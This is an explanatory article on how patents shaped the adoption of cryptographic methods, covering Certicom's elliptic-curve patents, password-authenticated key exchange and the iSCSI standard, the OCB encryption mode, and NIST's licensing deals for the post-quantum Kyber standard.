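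Certicom's claims extended beyond elliptic curves. In a disclosure to the IETF (2004), it asserted rights over ordinary Diffie–Hellman in IPsec. It offered a free licence only for the two smallest groups of numbers then in the standard. The licence did not cover the larger, safer groups, which were defined in a specification that the disclosure also named.

Certicom (2006) then offered free licences on request for elliptic curves in TLS and IPsec. The offer covered three government curves (P-256, P-384 and P-521). Companies that issued certificates using Certicom's techniques needed a separate licence. The IETF published its specification for elliptic curves in TLS four months after the offer. Certicom (2008) extended the free licences to SSH and S/MIME, but offered other curves only on reasonable and non-discriminatory terms.

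These limits suited a company making one product for one protocol but were awkward for OpenSSL, a general-purpose library whose developers cannot know which protocol or curve a user will choose. They also gave cautious programmers a legal reason to prefer the three government curves, regardless of the curves' technical merits.

One of the documents on Certicom's list described a general way to derive extra keys from a TLS connection, and readers took the listing as a claim that Certicom had patented the method. In July 2009 the person who had filled in the form explained that the document was listed only because the free licence covered the method's use with elliptic curves.

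### The NSA's licence

In October 2003, Certicom announced that the NSA had bought a non-exclusive, worldwide licence for US$25 million (Certicom, 2003). The licence covered 26 US patents and applications and their foreign counterparts, and the NSA could pass the rights on to manufacturers.

The NSA offered these sublicences free, with two restrictions. A product had to use curves whose prime was greater than 2²⁵⁵, and it had to be either certified for national security use or approved by the NSA, so a bank securing its website could not rely on the licence. Certicom's announcement gave the threshold as 2²⁵⁶, which would have excluded P-256, whose prime is slightly smaller. The NSA's figure must be the intended one, because P-256 was central to the agency's plans. That figure narrowly excluded Curve25519, whose prime is 2²⁵⁵ − 19.

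Only three of the 15 curves that NIST had standardised met the size requirement. Donald (2005), in *ECC patents?*, inferred that the NSA would have licensed more of them if it had believed Certicom's case. A simpler explanation is that the NSA licensed only the curves it intended to use. The purchase is weak evidence that the patents were valid, because $25 million was a modest price for removing a legal risk from military equipment. To outsiders, though, it looked as if a government agency had paid for a right to use elliptic curves that they lacked.

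### Certicom v. Sony

Certicom sued Sony in a federal court in Texas on May 30, 2007. Certicom (2007) said that the copy-protection technology in Sony's products infringed two of its patents, one on smart-card signatures and the other, US patent 6,563,928, on the defence against guessable keys. Claim 53 of that second patent covers choosing a mathematical group and a subgroup, picking a starting element that generates more than a set number of the subgroup's members, and using that element to make a key.

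Sony replied that all of this had already been published. Its filing, *Patent Invalidity Contentions for U.S. Patent No. 6,563,928* (Justia), cites a Japanese inventor's patent, a textbook by Koblitz and the Bender and Castagnoli article. It also cites a 1993 article Vanstone co-wrote and an October 1994 draft of an IEEE standard by Vanstone and two colleagues. Sony relied on the same draft against the smart-card patent, and called the phrase "greater than a predetermined number" too vague to be valid.

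The parties settled before the court reached a decision. The docket published by Justia (2007) lists a hearing on the meaning of the patent claims for June 11, 2009, but the judge dismissed the case on May 27. Each side paid its own costs, and Certicom remained free to sue again. Research In Motion, the maker of the BlackBerry, had bought Certicom earlier that year, so a change in business priorities may explain the settlement just as well as weakness in the patents would.

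Certicom filed a new statement on the day of the dismissal, according to the IETF's *Certicom's Statement about IPR related to RFC 4346, RFC 5246, RFC 5289* (2009). The next day, Martin (2009) told a World Wide Web Consortium group working on XML security that the dismissal might affect a decision due the following week. A ruling on the claims would have helped standards committees more than another statement from the patent owner.

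### Missing code and a safe specification

Sun Microsystems contributed elliptic-curve code to OpenSSL in 2002, and the project included it in a 2005 release. Many Linux users still did not get it, because Red Hat and Fedora, the free distribution it sponsors, removed the code from the copies of OpenSSL they shipped. Users were asking for it by 2007, but the maintainers cited legal concerns and restored it only in late 2013, at first for a few government curves. Gentoo, another distribution, disabled the code in copies meant for redistribution.

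McGrew and colleagues, who worked at Cisco and the NSA, tried to remove the uncertainty with RFC 6090, which the IETF published in February 2011. It specifies elliptic-curve cryptography using only old publications. Its key-agreement method draws only on sources published by 1989, and its signature method only on sources published by May 1994. The idea of sending only the *x*-coordinate came from Miller.

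RFC 6090 derives its signature method from a scheme that Koyama and Tsuruoka published in 1994, rather than from the ECDSA standard. It modifies the scheme with a conversion that Horster, Michels and Petersen published the same year. The result is mathematically equivalent to ECDSA, so software for either can check the other's signatures.

A patent filed long after those publications could not validly claim what they described. An earlier patent could, but most of those had expired by 2011. This protection against patent claims was weaker for signatures, because a patent filed in 1994 might have lasted until 2014. It also covered only the basic methods, so a programmer who added a newer shortcut for speed had to check separately whether that shortcut was patented. McGrew and colleagues blamed slow adoption on patent concerns, though they also mentioned a lack of freely available specifications.

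### How much time did the patents cost?

Elliptic curves are widely used. TLS 1.3, published in 2018, requires support for P-256 and recommends Curve25519. The quantum-resistant key exchange in today's major browsers also uses Curve25519, combined with a newer method. EIP's *The contentious role of intellectual property in cryptographic standardisation* (2026), an article from a patent law firm, says that elliptic curves "never achieved broad adoption", although it opens by calling them ubiquitous.

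Widespread use came late. In 2013 Joppe Bos and colleagues scanned the Internet and found that about one in ten TLS and SSH servers supported elliptic curves. By 2018, when Platon Kotzias and colleagues studied several years of TLS traffic, most connections used them to agree on keys.

| Year | Patents and licences | Use of elliptic curves |
|---|---|---|
| 2005–2006 | Free licences for TLS and IPsec | OpenSSL support; Curve25519 published |
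| 2011 | RFC 6090 | OpenSSH, the main SSH program, adds elliptic curves |
| 2013 | Main Certicom patents still in force | About 10% of TLS and SSH servers |
| 2014 | Main compression patent reaches 20 years | OpenSSH prefers Curve25519 for key agreement |
| 2015–2017 | Most MQV patents and both patents from the Sony case expire | Use in TLS continues to grow |
| 2018 | Hewlett-Packard's compression patent expires | Most TLS connections |

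Edward Snowden's disclosures about NSA surveillance in June 2013 are a more likely trigger for the growth than patent expiry or the arrival of a free alternative. After the disclosures, website operators wanted a fresh key for every connection, so that someone who later stole a server's main key could not read old traffic, and elliptic curves made this possible with little computation. Patent expiry cannot have started the growth, which began before most of the patents expired. Nor did the arrival of Curve25519, a free alternative that had been available for eight years when Bos and colleagues ran their scan.

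According to a comment under mimoo's list, a speaker called Kenny estimated in a webcast that patents delayed elliptic curves by 10 to 15 years. The report is second-hand, with no calculation to support the figure. The estimate implies that without the patents elliptic curves would have been in general use on the web by about 2000 to 2005, which is hard to believe. From 2000 RSA was free to use, familiar and already in every browser, and its keys were still short enough that few sites would have noticed a performance gain from switching. Windows XP, which many people used until 2014, could not use elliptic curves in its built-in TLS software, and replacing old computers would have taken years even without the patents.

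Distrust of the government curves explains less of the delay. The NSA had generated them from unexplained starting values, and some cryptographers had long been uneasy about this. Suspicion became widespread only in September 2013, when press reports suggested that the agency had planted a back door in a different elliptic-curve standard, a random-number generator called Dual_EC_DRBG. By then the use of elliptic curves was about to rise, and the suspicion mostly led people to switch from the government curves to Curve25519.

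The best-documented delay is eight years, from OpenSSL's release in 2005 to 2013, when Red Hat and Fedora restored the elliptic-curve code. Those systems ran a large share of the world's servers, and developers writing software for them could not rely on elliptic-curve support. Patent fears are a reasonable explanation for most of that delay, because the code existed and the maintainers had deliberately removed it. For the Internet as a whole, a delay of several years is plausible, but the evidence does not support 10 to 15 years.

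In one later case, the effect of a patent can be seen almost entirely apart from other factors. Certicom had patented a shortcut that speeds up arithmetic on certain curves, including the one Bitcoin uses. Bitcoin's developers wrote code for the shortcut years before the US patent expired in September 2020, but they kept it switched off by default until the following month.

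## Patents on password login protocols and on the OCB encryption mode

The Wi-Fi committee could replace OCB because three of its members built CCM, which was slower, from unpatented techniques. At about the same time, in late 2001, an IETF group working on network storage had a similar problem with a password protocol called SRP, but other companies held patents on the best-known alternatives. As a result, storage administrators went without a protection for weak passwords.

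### What an ordinary login exposes

On most websites, the browser sends the user's password through an encrypted connection, and the server checks it against a scrambled copy it has stored. The server therefore receives the password at every login. A fake site can also get the password by tricking the user into typing it there.

Some systems avoid sending the password. In CHAP, a protocol that dial-up providers used in the 1990s, the server sends a random number called a challenge. The user's computer puts the challenge and the password through a hash function, which is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse, and returns the result. The server also knows the password, so it repeats the calculation and compares the results. An eavesdropper who records the challenge and the response can try the same calculation with every word in a dictionary until one gives the same response.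 The server cannot stop this offline guessing by locking the account, because the attacker never contacts the server. At a billion guesses a second, trying every combination of eight lower-case letters takes about three and a half minutes.

Password-authenticated key exchange (PAKE) prevents an eavesdropper from testing password guesses against a recorded login. Steven Bellovin and Michael Merritt of AT&T Bell Laboratories published the first such protocol, EKE, in 1992. In its main version, the two sides run Diffie–Hellman but encrypt the numbers they exchange with the password. An eavesdropper who decrypts one of these numbers with a wrong password gets another random-looking number and cannot tell that the guess was wrong.

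David Jablon's SPEKE, from 1996, uses the password to determine the starting number for Diffie–Hellman. To illustrate with small numbers, suppose Alice and Bob both convert their password to 5, square it and divide by 23, which leaves a remainder of 2. They start from 2 and keep only the remainder after dividing by 23 in each later step. Alice picks the secret number 3 and sends 2³, which is 8. Bob picks 5 and sends the remainder of 2⁵, which is 9. Alice then cubes 9, Bob raises 8 to the fifth power, and both get 16, from which they make a key. If Bob's password had converted to 7, he would have started from 3 and sent 13, and Alice would have ended with 12 and Bob with 16. Each side then sends a hash based on its key, so a mismatch shows that the passwords differ.

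An eavesdropper sees 8 and 9. Every starting number the squaring step can produce, except 1, gives 8 when raised to some power, so the 8 fits every password equally well. An attacker has to take part in a login to test a guess, and a well-designed protocol allows one guess per attempt.

Small errors can make offline password guessing possible again. *SoK*, a survey of thirty years of these protocols (Hao and van Oorschot, 2022), describes one such error in EKE. An attacker who decrypts an intercepted message with a wrong password may get a number larger than the prime in use, which rules that password out. If the prime is three-quarters of the largest number the cipher can produce, each intercepted message eliminates about a quarter of the remaining wrong guesses, and 50 messages leave roughly one in 1.8 million. Choosing a prime close to the top of the range reduces how much each message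 reveals.

Thomas Wu of Stanford University published SRP in 1998. An SRP server stores a number computed from the password instead of the password. A thief who copies the server's files cannot log in with that number directly, but can use it to test password guesses offline.

### Three owners

Lucent, which AT&T had spun off in 1996, owned two US patents on EKE. They expired in 2011 and 2013. Phoenix Technologies, which made start-up software for PCs, had bought Jablon's company and owned the SPEKE patent. That patent was granted in 2001 and expired in 2017. Stanford had applied for a patent on SRP but offered a free licence for the published version and asked for no rights in return.

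Stanford could license only its own patent, however. SRP also combines a password with a Diffie–Hellman exchange, so Lucent's or Phoenix's patents might have covered it too.

The IETF's SSH group had discussed SRP in April 2001. A message to its list, *Re: SRP in OpenSSH draft protocol spec* (2001), summed up the position that a patent owner had to convince members that the patent would not get in the way, or else "the path of least resistance is to find another technology". SSH could use another technology because it already had other ways to log in.

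### How the storage group lost SRP

The IP Storage group was writing iSCSI, a protocol that lets a computer use a disk elsewhere on a network as if it were inside the machine. An intruder who logs in can read or overwrite the disk. By late 2001 the draft required every product to support SRP. Brim suggests that the patent question came up so late because SRP had become a proposed standard without going through a working group, so fewer people had looked at it with patents in mind.

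Lucent's replies appear in Carter (2002), *Lucent's Patent Statement pertaining to SRP in general, and RFC2945 specifically*. In November 2001 the company wrote that it might have essential patents but was unlikely to search for them, because of "the present strain on our resources". It invited the IETF to name any patents it was concerned about. Lucent had not proposed SRP, so its earlier general promise to the IETF did not apply.

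In December the group's co-chair listed the two EKE patents and the SPEKE patent by number in *SRP Intellectual Property Slides* (Black, 2001). Black wanted the group to stop relying on rumours, and asked members to consult experts in cryptography and law before posting opinions. A Lucent employee told the same meeting that the company was now researching whether its patents were essential, and would license any essential ones under its "normal" practices.

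Phoenix Technologies (2002) wrote in February that it was still investigating how its patent related to SRP. The letter also advertised BSPEKE, a version of SPEKE, as a "plug-and-play upgrade for SRP" that the other patents in the field did not affect. In March the company said its patent might apply to SRP and promised reasonable and non-discriminatory licences.

Lucent had decided not to say whether its patents applied, and its normal practices turned out not to include a promise of reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. At the group's March meeting, support for requiring SRP collapsed, and the group made it optional. Lucent then changed its position, and in a March 28 letter Carter promised reasonable terms for any essential patent to licensees that licensed their own patents in return. Carter also wrote that Lucent had not studied its patents in relation to SRP and did not plan to.

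Neither company had named a price, and the group still needed a new mandatory login method. In April, *DH-CHAP* (Black, 2002) proposed adding a Diffie–Hellman exchange to CHAP, so that the response would depend on a key an eavesdropper could not compute. In May, *PAK*, by MacKenzie (2002) of Lucent, proposed another password protocol for iSCSI.

The group adopted neither and chose plain CHAP, restricted to machine-generated random keys of at least 96 bits. The IESG's *Protocol Action*, the approval notice from the IETF's steering group, records that the working group considered SRP "the technically valid solution" and that a strong dissenter objected because patent claims would leave implementers unsure of their position. This is better evidence that patents affected the choice than exists for OCB or elliptic curves, because it dates from the decision and gives no technical objection to SRP.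 The finished security specification, Aboba (2004), *Securing Block Storage Protocols over IP*, still has an appendix of numbers for use with SRP.

### What storage users lost

Black compared the three login methods attack by attack:

| Weakness | CHAP | DH-CHAP | SRP |
|---|---|---|---|
| An eavesdropper can guess passwords offline | Yes | No | No |
| A fake storage server can collect what it needs for offline guessing | Yes | Yes | No |
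| The real server, or a login server behind it, must have the secret itself | Yes | Yes | No |

The random key makes up for the first two weaknesses. Trying all 2⁹⁶ keys at a billion a second would take about 2.5 trillion years, so an administrator who follows the rule is as safe from offline guessing as one who uses SRP. But the key is inconvenient because nobody can memorise it, and Black imagined administrators carrying keys between machines on floppy disks. A computer that starts up from a network disk may also need the key before it has loaded the software that accepts keys.

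Administrators who chose a memorable password anyway lost the most, because SRP would have protected them from eavesdroppers and CHAP does not. Encrypting the whole connection with IPsec would also have helped. The standard required products to include IPsec, but users could leave it off. In *Re: NetBSD iSCSI HOWTOs*, a message to a NetBSD mailing list, Crooks (2006) wrote that many platforms lacked IPsec, that it was hard to fit into small appliances, and that SRP had "no takeup anywhere that I can see". Another developer replied that manufacturers were ignoring the specification. No count exists of storage systems that attackers broke into by guessing CHAP passwords, and many companies keep storage traffic on a separate network where eavesdropping is difficult.

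### CPace and OPAQUE

In June 2019 the IETF asked for proposals for a standard PAKE, and its cryptography research group, the CFRG, announced two winners in March 2020. CPace is for two parties that both have the password, such as a phone and a device it is pairing with. OPAQUE is for a user logging in to a server.

The IETF began its selection two years after the SPEKE patent expired, and it chose CPace, a variant of SPEKE. CPace keeps SPEKE's central idea of deriving the starting number from the password, but also mixes in the parties' names and a session identifier. The patent's expiry may have helped, but Hao and van Oorschot attribute the timing to TLS 1.3, published in 2018. TLS 1.3 has a mode for parties who already share a secret. If that secret is a password, the mode is open to offline guessing, so the IETF had a new use for a PAKE.

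OPAQUE protects passwords better than SRP when an attacker breaks into the server. The user's device converts the password to a point on an elliptic curve, multiplies it by a random number to disguise it, and sends the result to the server. The server multiplies this by a secret number it keeps for that user and sends it back. The device removes the disguise and uses the result to unlock its login key. None of these steps reveals the password to the server. An attacker who steals the server's secrets can still guess passwords offline, but cannot prepare a table of guesses before the theft.

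The CFRG published the OPAQUE specification as RFC 9807 in July 2025, when CPace was still a draft. The document is informational, so OPAQUE is not an Internet standard. WhatsApp has used OPAQUE since 2021 to protect the keys to encrypted backups. *Reverse Online Guessing Attacks on PAKE Protocols* (Christian, Gadwalkar and colleagues, February 2026) still described PAKE protocols as "not yet widely deployed". The paper also points out that if the password is the only proof of the server's identity, an attacker can pose as the server and test password guesses on the users who connect.

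### Patents or the password box?

The security researcher Ross Anderson said that conflicting patent claims on authentication protocols were one of two main reasons why nobody had managed to improve browser security and deal with phishing. When Huitema was asked in 2014 which patents Anderson meant, he thought that people would use EKE more often if they were not worried about its patents.

Hao and van Oorschot argue that the web had a more basic problem, which is that a PAKE protects a password only if the user types it into software that runs the protocol. On a web page, the site supplies the code that draws the password box, so a phishing page can draw an identical box and send the password straight to the attacker. To prevent this, browsers would need a password prompt that web pages could not imitate, and users would have to refuse to type their passwords anywhere else.

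The record since the patents expired supports Hao and van Oorschot. The last EKE patent ended in 2013 and the SPEKE patent in 2017, yet websites still collect passwords in ordinary forms. A 2007 attempt to add SRP to TLS also did not lead to wide use, and participants on the CFRG's mailing list later called the idea "a solution in search of a problem". PAKE did better where an app or operating system controls the password prompt. Apple used SRP to recover iCloud keychains, BlackBerry used SPEKE in its messenger, and electronic passports and current Wi-Fi security use other PAKE protocols. Several of these deployments began while at least one of the patents was in force.

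Technical flaws also discouraged adoption. The IEEE began standardising PAKE protocols in 2000, expecting the work to take four years, but finished in 2008. Researchers found security problems in nearly all the protocols the IEEE selected. For example, the version of SRP that the storage group had considered let an attacker test two passwords per attempt instead of one. The IEEE withdrew the standard in 2019.

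Patents were probably a secondary obstacle on the web, but they were the deciding factor for iSCSI. The other obstacles don't explain what happened to iSCSI, because administrators enter storage passwords into the storage software rather than a web page, and the flaw in SRP was minor and became known too late to have influenced the group.

### One pass or two

OCB belongs to a different part of cryptography, in which the two sides already share a strong key. Its purpose is authenticated encryption, which hides a message and also reveals tampering. Rogaway's question-and-answer page, *OCB*, gives the method in full. In outline, it has four steps:

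1. The sender picks a number that it has never used with this key, such as a counter, and encrypts it to get a 16-byte mask.
2. For each 16-byte block of the message, the sender updates the mask with a very cheap operation, combines it with the block, encrypts the result, and combines the mask with the output.
3. Along the way the sender keeps a checksum, which is all the message blocks combined.
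4. At the end the sender masks and encrypts the checksum, and attaches the result to the message as a tag.

The recipient reverses the steps and compares tags. If someone alters an encrypted block, it decrypts to unpredictable nonsense, which changes the checksum. Swapping two blocks has the same effect, because each position has its own mask.

CCM, the Wi-Fi committee's replacement for OCB, processes the message twice. One pass runs every block through the cipher in a chain to produce the authentication tag. The other encrypts a series of counter values and combines the output with the message to hide its contents. The chain is slow on modern hardware because each step needs the result of the previous one.

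David McGrew and John Viega designed GCM soon afterwards, and it was a better free alternative. It encrypts the message in the same way as CCM but computes the tag by multiplication, which hardware can do for many blocks in parallel. McGrew and Viega designed it for very fast network equipment, where CCM could not keep up, and did not patent it. NIST approved CCM in 2004 and GCM in 2007.

Rogaway and Wagner published formulas for OCB and CCM that let us compare the work needed for a 1,500-byte message, which has 94 blocks and is about the size of a full network packet. The speeds come from tests that OCB's designers published in 2011. Those tests used longer messages and an Intel processor with built-in AES instructions.

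| Mode | Uses of the cipher | Multiplications | Processor cycles per byte |
|---|---|---|---|
| OCB | 96 | 0 | About 1.5 |
| GCM | 95 | 95 | About 3.7 |
| CCM | 190 | 0 | About 4.2 |

On that processor, encrypting a gigabyte a second would have taken about half of a 3 GHz core with OCB and one and a quarter cores with GCM. Intel later made the multiplication much faster, which narrowed the gap. In 2001 Rogaway had described the choice for software as, for example, using 15% or 30% of the available processor time for encryption. He expected little difference in an ordinary Wi-Fi card, where dedicated hardware would handle the encryption.

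### Twenty years of OCB licences

The Wi-Fi security standard kept OCB only as an option. *OCB Authenticated-Encryption* (Krovetz and Rogaway, 2014) identifies this option as the 2001 version of OCB. Later versions of Wi-Fi added GCM. TLS 1.3 made GCM mandatory and does not offer OCB.

Rogaway made the terms easier over time. In 2001 he promised reasonable licences, and a year later he offered Wi-Fi manufacturers fixed prices. Rogaway (2005) disclosed the patent to the IETF when he proposed OCB there. In January 2013, his *License for Open Source Software Implementations of OCB* (Rogaway, 2013) allowed free use in open-source programs. *License for Non-Military Software Implementations of OCB* (Rogaway, 2013), dated one day later, did the same for other non-military software. Neither licence covered hardware, so Wi-Fi chip manufacturers still had to negotiate.

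Rogaway confirmed in February 2021 that he had abandoned all his OCB patents and put his rights in the public domain (Rogaway, 2021, *Re: OCB patents are abandoned; freely usable*). He had been telling people so "for quite some time" but had never announced it properly. The patents had little time left anyway. Rogaway filed his first provisional application in October 2000 and had to file a full one within a year, so the original patent would normally have expired by October 2021.

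Two days after the announcement, Werner Koch (2021), in *OCB statement from Rogaway*, told the OpenPGP group that it could now make OCB mandatory and EAX, a slower unpatented mode, optional. The group did so in its 2024 standard for encrypted email and files. OCB had not changed in the meantime and EAX was still available, so the patent is the obvious reason the group had not required OCB earlier.

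mimoo wrote that patents had kept people from adopting OCB at all, which goes too far. Mosh, a free program for remote logins, has used it since 2012. Most systems had settled on GCM by 2021, though, and had little to gain from switching.

The delay may have spared some users a security failure. In 2018 researchers broke OCB2, the second version, which was by then an international standard. They could forge messages and, soon afterwards, decrypt them. The designers' published proof that OCB2 was secure contained an error. The attacks do not work on the original version or on the third, which OpenPGP uses, but they support Ferguson and colleagues' warning to the Wi-Fi committee about new cryptography. Rogaway had replied to that warning on his page that proofs made a long waiting period largely unnecessary.

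### The value of a free substitute

The two committees faced similar patent problems. In each case, the inventor offered clear licence terms, but two outsiders had patent claims that nobody could assess: IBM and Gligor for OCB, and Lucent and Phoenix for SRP. Stanford's terms for SRP were better than Rogaway's for OCB because Stanford's licence was free. If the inventor's terms had decided the outcome, SRP should have had the better chance of adoption.

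Both patented methods had free substitutes, but the substitutes differed in how much they required of users. CCM gave Wi-Fi users the same kind of protection as OCB, and the chip could easily handle the extra work. CHAP left the extra work to administrators, who had to create and move long random keys, and its protection failed if they took a shortcut.

In 2008, Feng Hao and Peter Ryan published J-PAKE, a better substitute for SRP, without patenting it. On elliptic curves, each side must perform 11 slow multiplications, compared with two for the most efficient PAKE, but a storage connection logs in only once per session. The IETF kept CHAP when it revised iSCSI in 2014, although J-PAKE was available and the EKE patents had expired. Leech (2025) reports in *Hashing algorithm used with iSCSI for CHAP authentication* that the standard still requires support for CHAP with MD5, a hash function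 from 1992. Leech and a colleague at Red Hat worked with Black to register newer hash functions as options, but a stronger hash function does not stop an eavesdropper from guessing a weak password.

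## Post-quantum encryption: clearing patents before the standard was final

In July 2022 NIST chose an encryption method called Kyber to replace the key exchange that protects most web traffic. Outsiders held patents that might cover Kyber, and NIST arranged free licences two years before it published the final standard. The Wi-Fi and storage committees had instead each made a patented mechanism optional and required a different one.

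### Recorded traffic and Google's experiment

RSA and elliptic curves depend on calculations that ordinary computers cannot reverse in any useful time. A large enough quantum computer, a machine that calculates with the quantum states of particles, could reverse them. Nobody is known to have built one, but an eavesdropper can store encrypted traffic today and decrypt it if such a machine arrives. A medical record intercepted in 2020 might become readable in 2035, and no later upgrade would protect it. Post-quantum methods run on ordinary computers and are meant to resist attacks by both ordinary and quantum computers, so each year of delay in adopting them adds to the traffic at risk.

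In July 2016, Google began testing a post-quantum method called New Hope on a small share of connections between Chrome and its servers. It combined New Hope with Curve25519 so that the connections would stay safe if either method held. Google hoped to replace New Hope with something better within two years. In November it announced that it would end the experiment, saying it did not want to create a de facto standard.

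Bernstein offers another explanation in *Plagiarism as a patent amplifier* (2022), on the cr.yp.to blog. The mathematician Jintai Ding had reportedly told Google that one of his patents covered New Hope, and asked for money. The story is second-hand, and Google's own explanation is plausible, but it had spread among cryptographers by the end of 2016 and could discourage other companies whether or not it was true.

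### Key exchange with errors

New Hope and Kyber resemble Diffie–Hellman with small random errors added. Suppose everyone starts from 37 and keeps only the remainder after dividing by 101. Alice picks the secret number 2, adds an error of 1 to 2 × 37, and publishes 75. Bob picks 3, subtracts an error of 1 from 3 × 37, and publishes 9. Alice doubles Bob's number and gets 18, while Bob triples Alice's and gets 23. The errors keep the two results from matching exactly.

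To send a 1, Bob adds 50 to his result and sends 73. To send a 0, he sends 23. Alice subtracts 18, which leaves 55 or 5, and rounds that to 50 or 0. Real systems replace each number with polynomials with hundreds of coefficients, and the errors then make it impractical to work out the secrets from the published values.

Philippe Gaborit and Carlos Aguilar-Melchor of the University of Limoges applied for a French patent on an exchange of this kind in February 2010. The university and CNRS, the French national research agency, owned the resulting patents in France, the United States and elsewhere. Ding applied for a patent in 2012 on a more compact exchange, in which Bob's second message needs only one bit per coefficient. Bernstein calculates that this cuts what Bob sends from 3,478 bytes to 1,867 for polynomials of the size New Hope used. Ding's US patent lasts until 2033.

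New Hope's designers had built on a 2014 paper by Chris Peikert, which presented the size reduction as new. Bernstein argues that they would have been more likely to find the patent if Peikert had credited Ding. Anyone can search patents by inventor, whereas Bernstein's search for the word "cryptography" returned 106,778 results. In December 2016 the designers published a version intended to avoid Ding's technique.

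### What NIST could require

NIST opened a competition for post-quantum standards in December 2016 and received 69 complete submissions. Every team had to sign a statement about patents on its own algorithm and say how it would license them. Moody (2018) reminded participants in *Signed Statements* that NIST accepted patented methods in principle if there were technical reasons to use them, but that it would take into account anything that might hinder adoption.

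These statements did not cover patents that a team might hold on its rivals' algorithms. Ding entered a key exchange in the competition. Gaborit and Aguilar-Melchor helped design two candidates, BIKE and HQC, and CNRS gave up its patent claims on both. None of this obliged Ding or CNRS to license their patents for use in Kyber, which another team had designed.

During the third round, Moody acknowledged that third-party patent claims were a challenge, particularly for lattice methods, the mathematical family that includes Kyber. NIST could not rule on whether a patent covered a candidate, since that was a legal question, and it had little money to buy licences for users. Moody asked companies how royalties would affect their willingness to adopt each finalist.

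### Did the patents cover Kyber?

In October 2021, two of Kyber's designers argued that the French patent does not apply to Kyber (Lyubashevsky and Stehlé, 2021, *Non-applicability of the Gaborit&Aguilar-Melchor patent to Kyber and Saber*). They reasoned that the patented scheme relies on multiplication giving the same result in either order, as 3 × 5 and 5 × 3 do, whereas Kyber multiplies matrices (grids of values) and vectors (lists of values), for which the order matters.

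Lyubashevsky and two colleagues had published a matrix version in December 2009, two months before the patent application. If the patent covered matrices, it would be invalid because it would also cover that earlier work, and if it did not, it would not cover Kyber. Bernstein had used the same kind of argument to defend Curve25519 against Certicom's compression patent.

CNRS had also made statements that helped Kyber. In 2017 the British law firm Keltie challenged the European patent for an undisclosed client. CNRS replied that any expert would understand the claim to require multiplication in which order does not matter. It added that the patent would not stop others from protecting schemes without that property.

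The European Patent Office rejected the challenge, and Keltie withdrew its appeal in October 2021. Days later, Bernstein (2021), in *Patent update*, dismissed the idea that such small changes avoid a patent, citing a US Supreme Court decision on when courts may treat a substitute as equivalent. CNRS's statements to European officials also might not have bound an American court. A patent owner could also point out that the entries in Kyber's matrices are polynomials, which give the same product when multiplied in either order.

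The dispute over Ding's patent concerned Kyber's compression, which shortens messages by rounding values. Peikert argued in 2021 that this technique was well known before Ding applied for the patent and that the patent did not claim it. Bernstein replied that the earlier rounding methods could not have shortened messages as much as Ding's method did. No court settled either dispute before NIST had to choose.

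Both sides had a stake in the outcome. Lyubashevsky and Stehlé were defending their own design, and Bernstein had helped design a rival, NTRU Prime, though one version of it faced the same patents. Bernstein wanted NIST to postpone Kyber until 2033 unless the owners abandoned their patents. In the same discussion, Markku-Juhani Saarinen, who designs computer hardware, expected the owners to negotiate a one-off deal but agreed that a per-unit fee would prevent adoption.

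Greg Maxwell explained that even modest fees would matter. An extra copy of a browser costs almost nothing to produce, so any royalty is a considerable expense, and developers can keep using existing encryption, which still works. If a developer decides not to pay, users bear the risk that someone will decrypt their messages decades later.

### Kyber or NTRU

NIST planned to standardise one of three similar finalists: Kyber, Saber or NTRU. NTRU dated from 1996, and its patents no longer restricted anyone. Lyubashevsky and Stehlé opposed paying CNRS anything substantial, because they thought its patent had contributed nothing to the science. They suggested taking about six months to design a better version of NTRU if NIST wanted to avoid the patent risk. They said the new version could be 15 times faster.

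NIST's *Third Round Status Report*, published with the 2022 selection, describes patents as "a factor" in the decision. NIST was confident in the security of all three finalists and thought most applications could use any of them. It found the mathematical problem behind Kyber "marginally more convincing" than the alternatives, and Kyber was at or near the top of most speed tests. On an ordinary PC, the combined overhead of computing and sending data was less than 30% higher for NTRU than for Kyber.

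NIST chose Kyber but warned that it might switch to NTRU if the patent agreements were not signed by the end of 2022. The patents did not change its choice. The warning probably strengthened NIST's position in the negotiations, because a patent covering Kyber would have been worth much less if the world had adopted NTRU.

The negotiations delayed the announcement. According to cr.yp.to's *Patent timeline*, an internal draft from March 2, 2022 already named Kyber and said that NIST had reached agreements. In April NIST blamed the delay on legal and procedural steps, and in July it announced the choice. Bernstein (2022) put the delay at half a year and called it "half a year of data given away to attackers", but the draft supports a delay of about four months. It is less clear whether the final standard, which took another two years, would have come out earlier without the negotiations.

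NIST had long wanted an alternative that did not depend on lattices, and in March 2025 it selected HQC as its next key-exchange method. Patents played no visible part in the choice. CNRS had already given up its patent claims on HQC and one other candidate.

### What the licences allow

CNRS says that it signed its licence on July 5, 2022. By November 30 NIST had confirmed that both licences were signed and published excerpts. They let anyone use the patents without applying for permission, as long as the use falls within the licensed definition of the algorithm. NIST gives these terms for the two groups of patents:

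| Term | Ding patents | French patents |
|---|---|---|
| Who may use them | Any implementer, commercial or not, and its end users | Same |
| Where | Worldwide | Same |
| Royalty | None | None |
| NIST's own versions | Published NIST standards based on Kyber | The algorithm NIST selected and NIST standards based on it |
| Other bodies' standards | Only as far as their parameters are identical to NIST's | Standards based on the selected algorithm |
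| Modified parameters | Expressly excluded | No such exclusion in the excerpts |

An engineer who changes Kyber's parameters to fit a small sensor therefore loses the protection of the Ding licence. So does a company that follows another country's standard with different parameters, although the French licence might still cover it. The product might not infringe, but the owner kept the right to enforce the patents outside the licence. The engineer would have to negotiate, accept the risk of a lawsuit or wait for the patents to expire.

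This restriction could matter if new attacks make larger parameters desirable. In December 2026, KBY Technologies' *Anthropic Lattice Quantum Algorithm* reported that a Claude model had found a quantum algorithm for some lattice problems, though the algorithm does not break the standard. If a later result required new parameters, the Ding licence would cover them only once NIST put them in a standard, so a company that changed its own products before then would not be covered.

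The licences also left other patent claims unresolved. ISARA, a Canadian security company, made a separate promise not to assert its patents against the standard. Its *NIST Grant* excludes anyone who does not make the same promise in return, and preserves ISARA's rights over any part of a product that the standard does not require. Yunlei Zhao, who had worked on a competing method, said in May 2022 that several of his patents covered Kyber. Zhao wanted credit rather than money, but did not sign a licence with NIST.

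In August 2024, NIST published the finished standard as ML-KEM, for protecting information sent over public networks, along with standards for two signature methods (NIST, 2024). Bernstein (2023) still objected to the licences, complaining that NIST could have recommended NTRU in 2021 but had picked an option whose patent licence would not take effect until 2024. The wording of the Ding licence supports the point about timing, because it covers published NIST standards, and none based on Kyber existed until 2024.

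Bernstein also asked whether NIST had evaluated Zhao's claim and why it had not released the full licences. One excerpt makes Ding's release of claims for past infringement depend on a payment from NIST, but EIP notes that the amount is not public. NIST said that it and the patent owners both wanted to make the patents freely available to everyone implementing the algorithm. The licensing deal met Maxwell's objection about royalties, but lawyers could not check the complete contracts.

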